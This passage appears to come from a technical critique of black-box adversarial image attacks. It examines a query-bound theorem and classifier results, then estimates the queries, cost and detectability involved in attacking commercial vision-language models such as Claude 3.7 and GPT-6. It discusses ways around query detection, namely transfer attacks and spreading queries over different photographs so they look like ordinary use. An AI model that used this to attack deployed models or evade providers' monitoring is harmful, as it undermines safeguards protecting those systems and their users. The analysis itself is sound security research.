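where δ is the radius of the first search region, γ is the surrogate's steepest slope, κ is the confidence it must have on its training images, and t is the shrinking factor, 0.99.

The guarantee assumes that the attack fools the surrogate in every region, however small. If the victim labels every image within the first region correctly, the surrogate learns those labels, and once the region is small enough, it gives the correct label everywhere inside. The attack then fails, and the assumption no longer holds. The theorem therefore can't show that a victim has an adversarial perturbation at ε = 4. Chistyakova and Pautov consider their assumptions checkable in practice, but say future work should relax this one.

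The bound can also exceed the number of queries available. If a surrogate's score can change by 0.5 when pixel values move by half a level, γ is at least 255. With κ = 0.4 and the experiments' δ = 0.125, the bound is about 440 rounds. On ImageNet, the attack used 300 of its 500 queries for the first training set.

In the experiments, the attack succeeded on all 100 images for every victim. It used nearly all its allowed queries, partly because it restarted after each success to look for a smaller perturbation. The table gives the largest change to any pixel value, averaged over the images and converted to levels.

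| Victim | Victim returns labels | Victim returns scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 39 | 31 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 42 | 37 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 14 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 18 | 13 |

On ImageNet, these changes are about eight to ten times the ε = 4 threshold. Three of the four ImageNet averages also exceed the stated search radius of 32 levels, possibly because the attack starts from randomly shifted copies of the image. The other methods compared needed even larger changes, so the result is a gain in efficiency at around 500 queries, but it provides little evidence about imperceptible attacks.

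### Querying a commercial vision-language model

The query counts above all come from image classifiers, and several of the conditions behind them don't hold for a commercial vision-language model. For example, the probes in Cheng and colleagues' settings change a typical pixel value by 0.0001 on the 0 to 1 scale. That is about a fortieth of the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. Larger probes would survive the upload, but they measure the gradient less accurately because the loss is not linear.

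Text answers also vary from one try to the next. Suppose the attacker rates each description from 0 to 1, ratings for the same image have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a small change to the image shifts the average rating by 0.01. The attacker would need about 800 answers for each version of the image to tell fairly reliably whether the change helped, and random search makes hundreds of such decisions.

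Queries also take time and money. Attacking a single image with 10,000 queries takes almost three hours at one query per second, and costs $100 at one cent per query. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) notes that query attacks may need tens of thousands of queries per image, and that time, cost or a detection system could rule them out. Detection seems feasible in principle, because thousands of nearly identical images from one account would be unusual. A transfer attack avoids this pattern because it sends only the finished image.

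An attacker needs far fewer queries to choose a surrogate than to estimate a gradient. In Zhao and colleagues' tests at ε = 16, images made with one pair of CLIP encoders fooled Claude 3.7 70% of the time, and images made with another pair fooled it 6% of the time. Twenty images from each pair would produce about 14 successes for the first and one for the second, so 40 queries are enough to pick the better pair. At ε = 4 the differences are smaller, and telling a success rate of 13% from one of 4% would take roughly 150 images per set of surrogates. Each query can use a different photograph, so the queries would also look more like ordinary use. But this method can only find the best surrogate the attacker already has, and that may not be close enough to the GPT-6 models.
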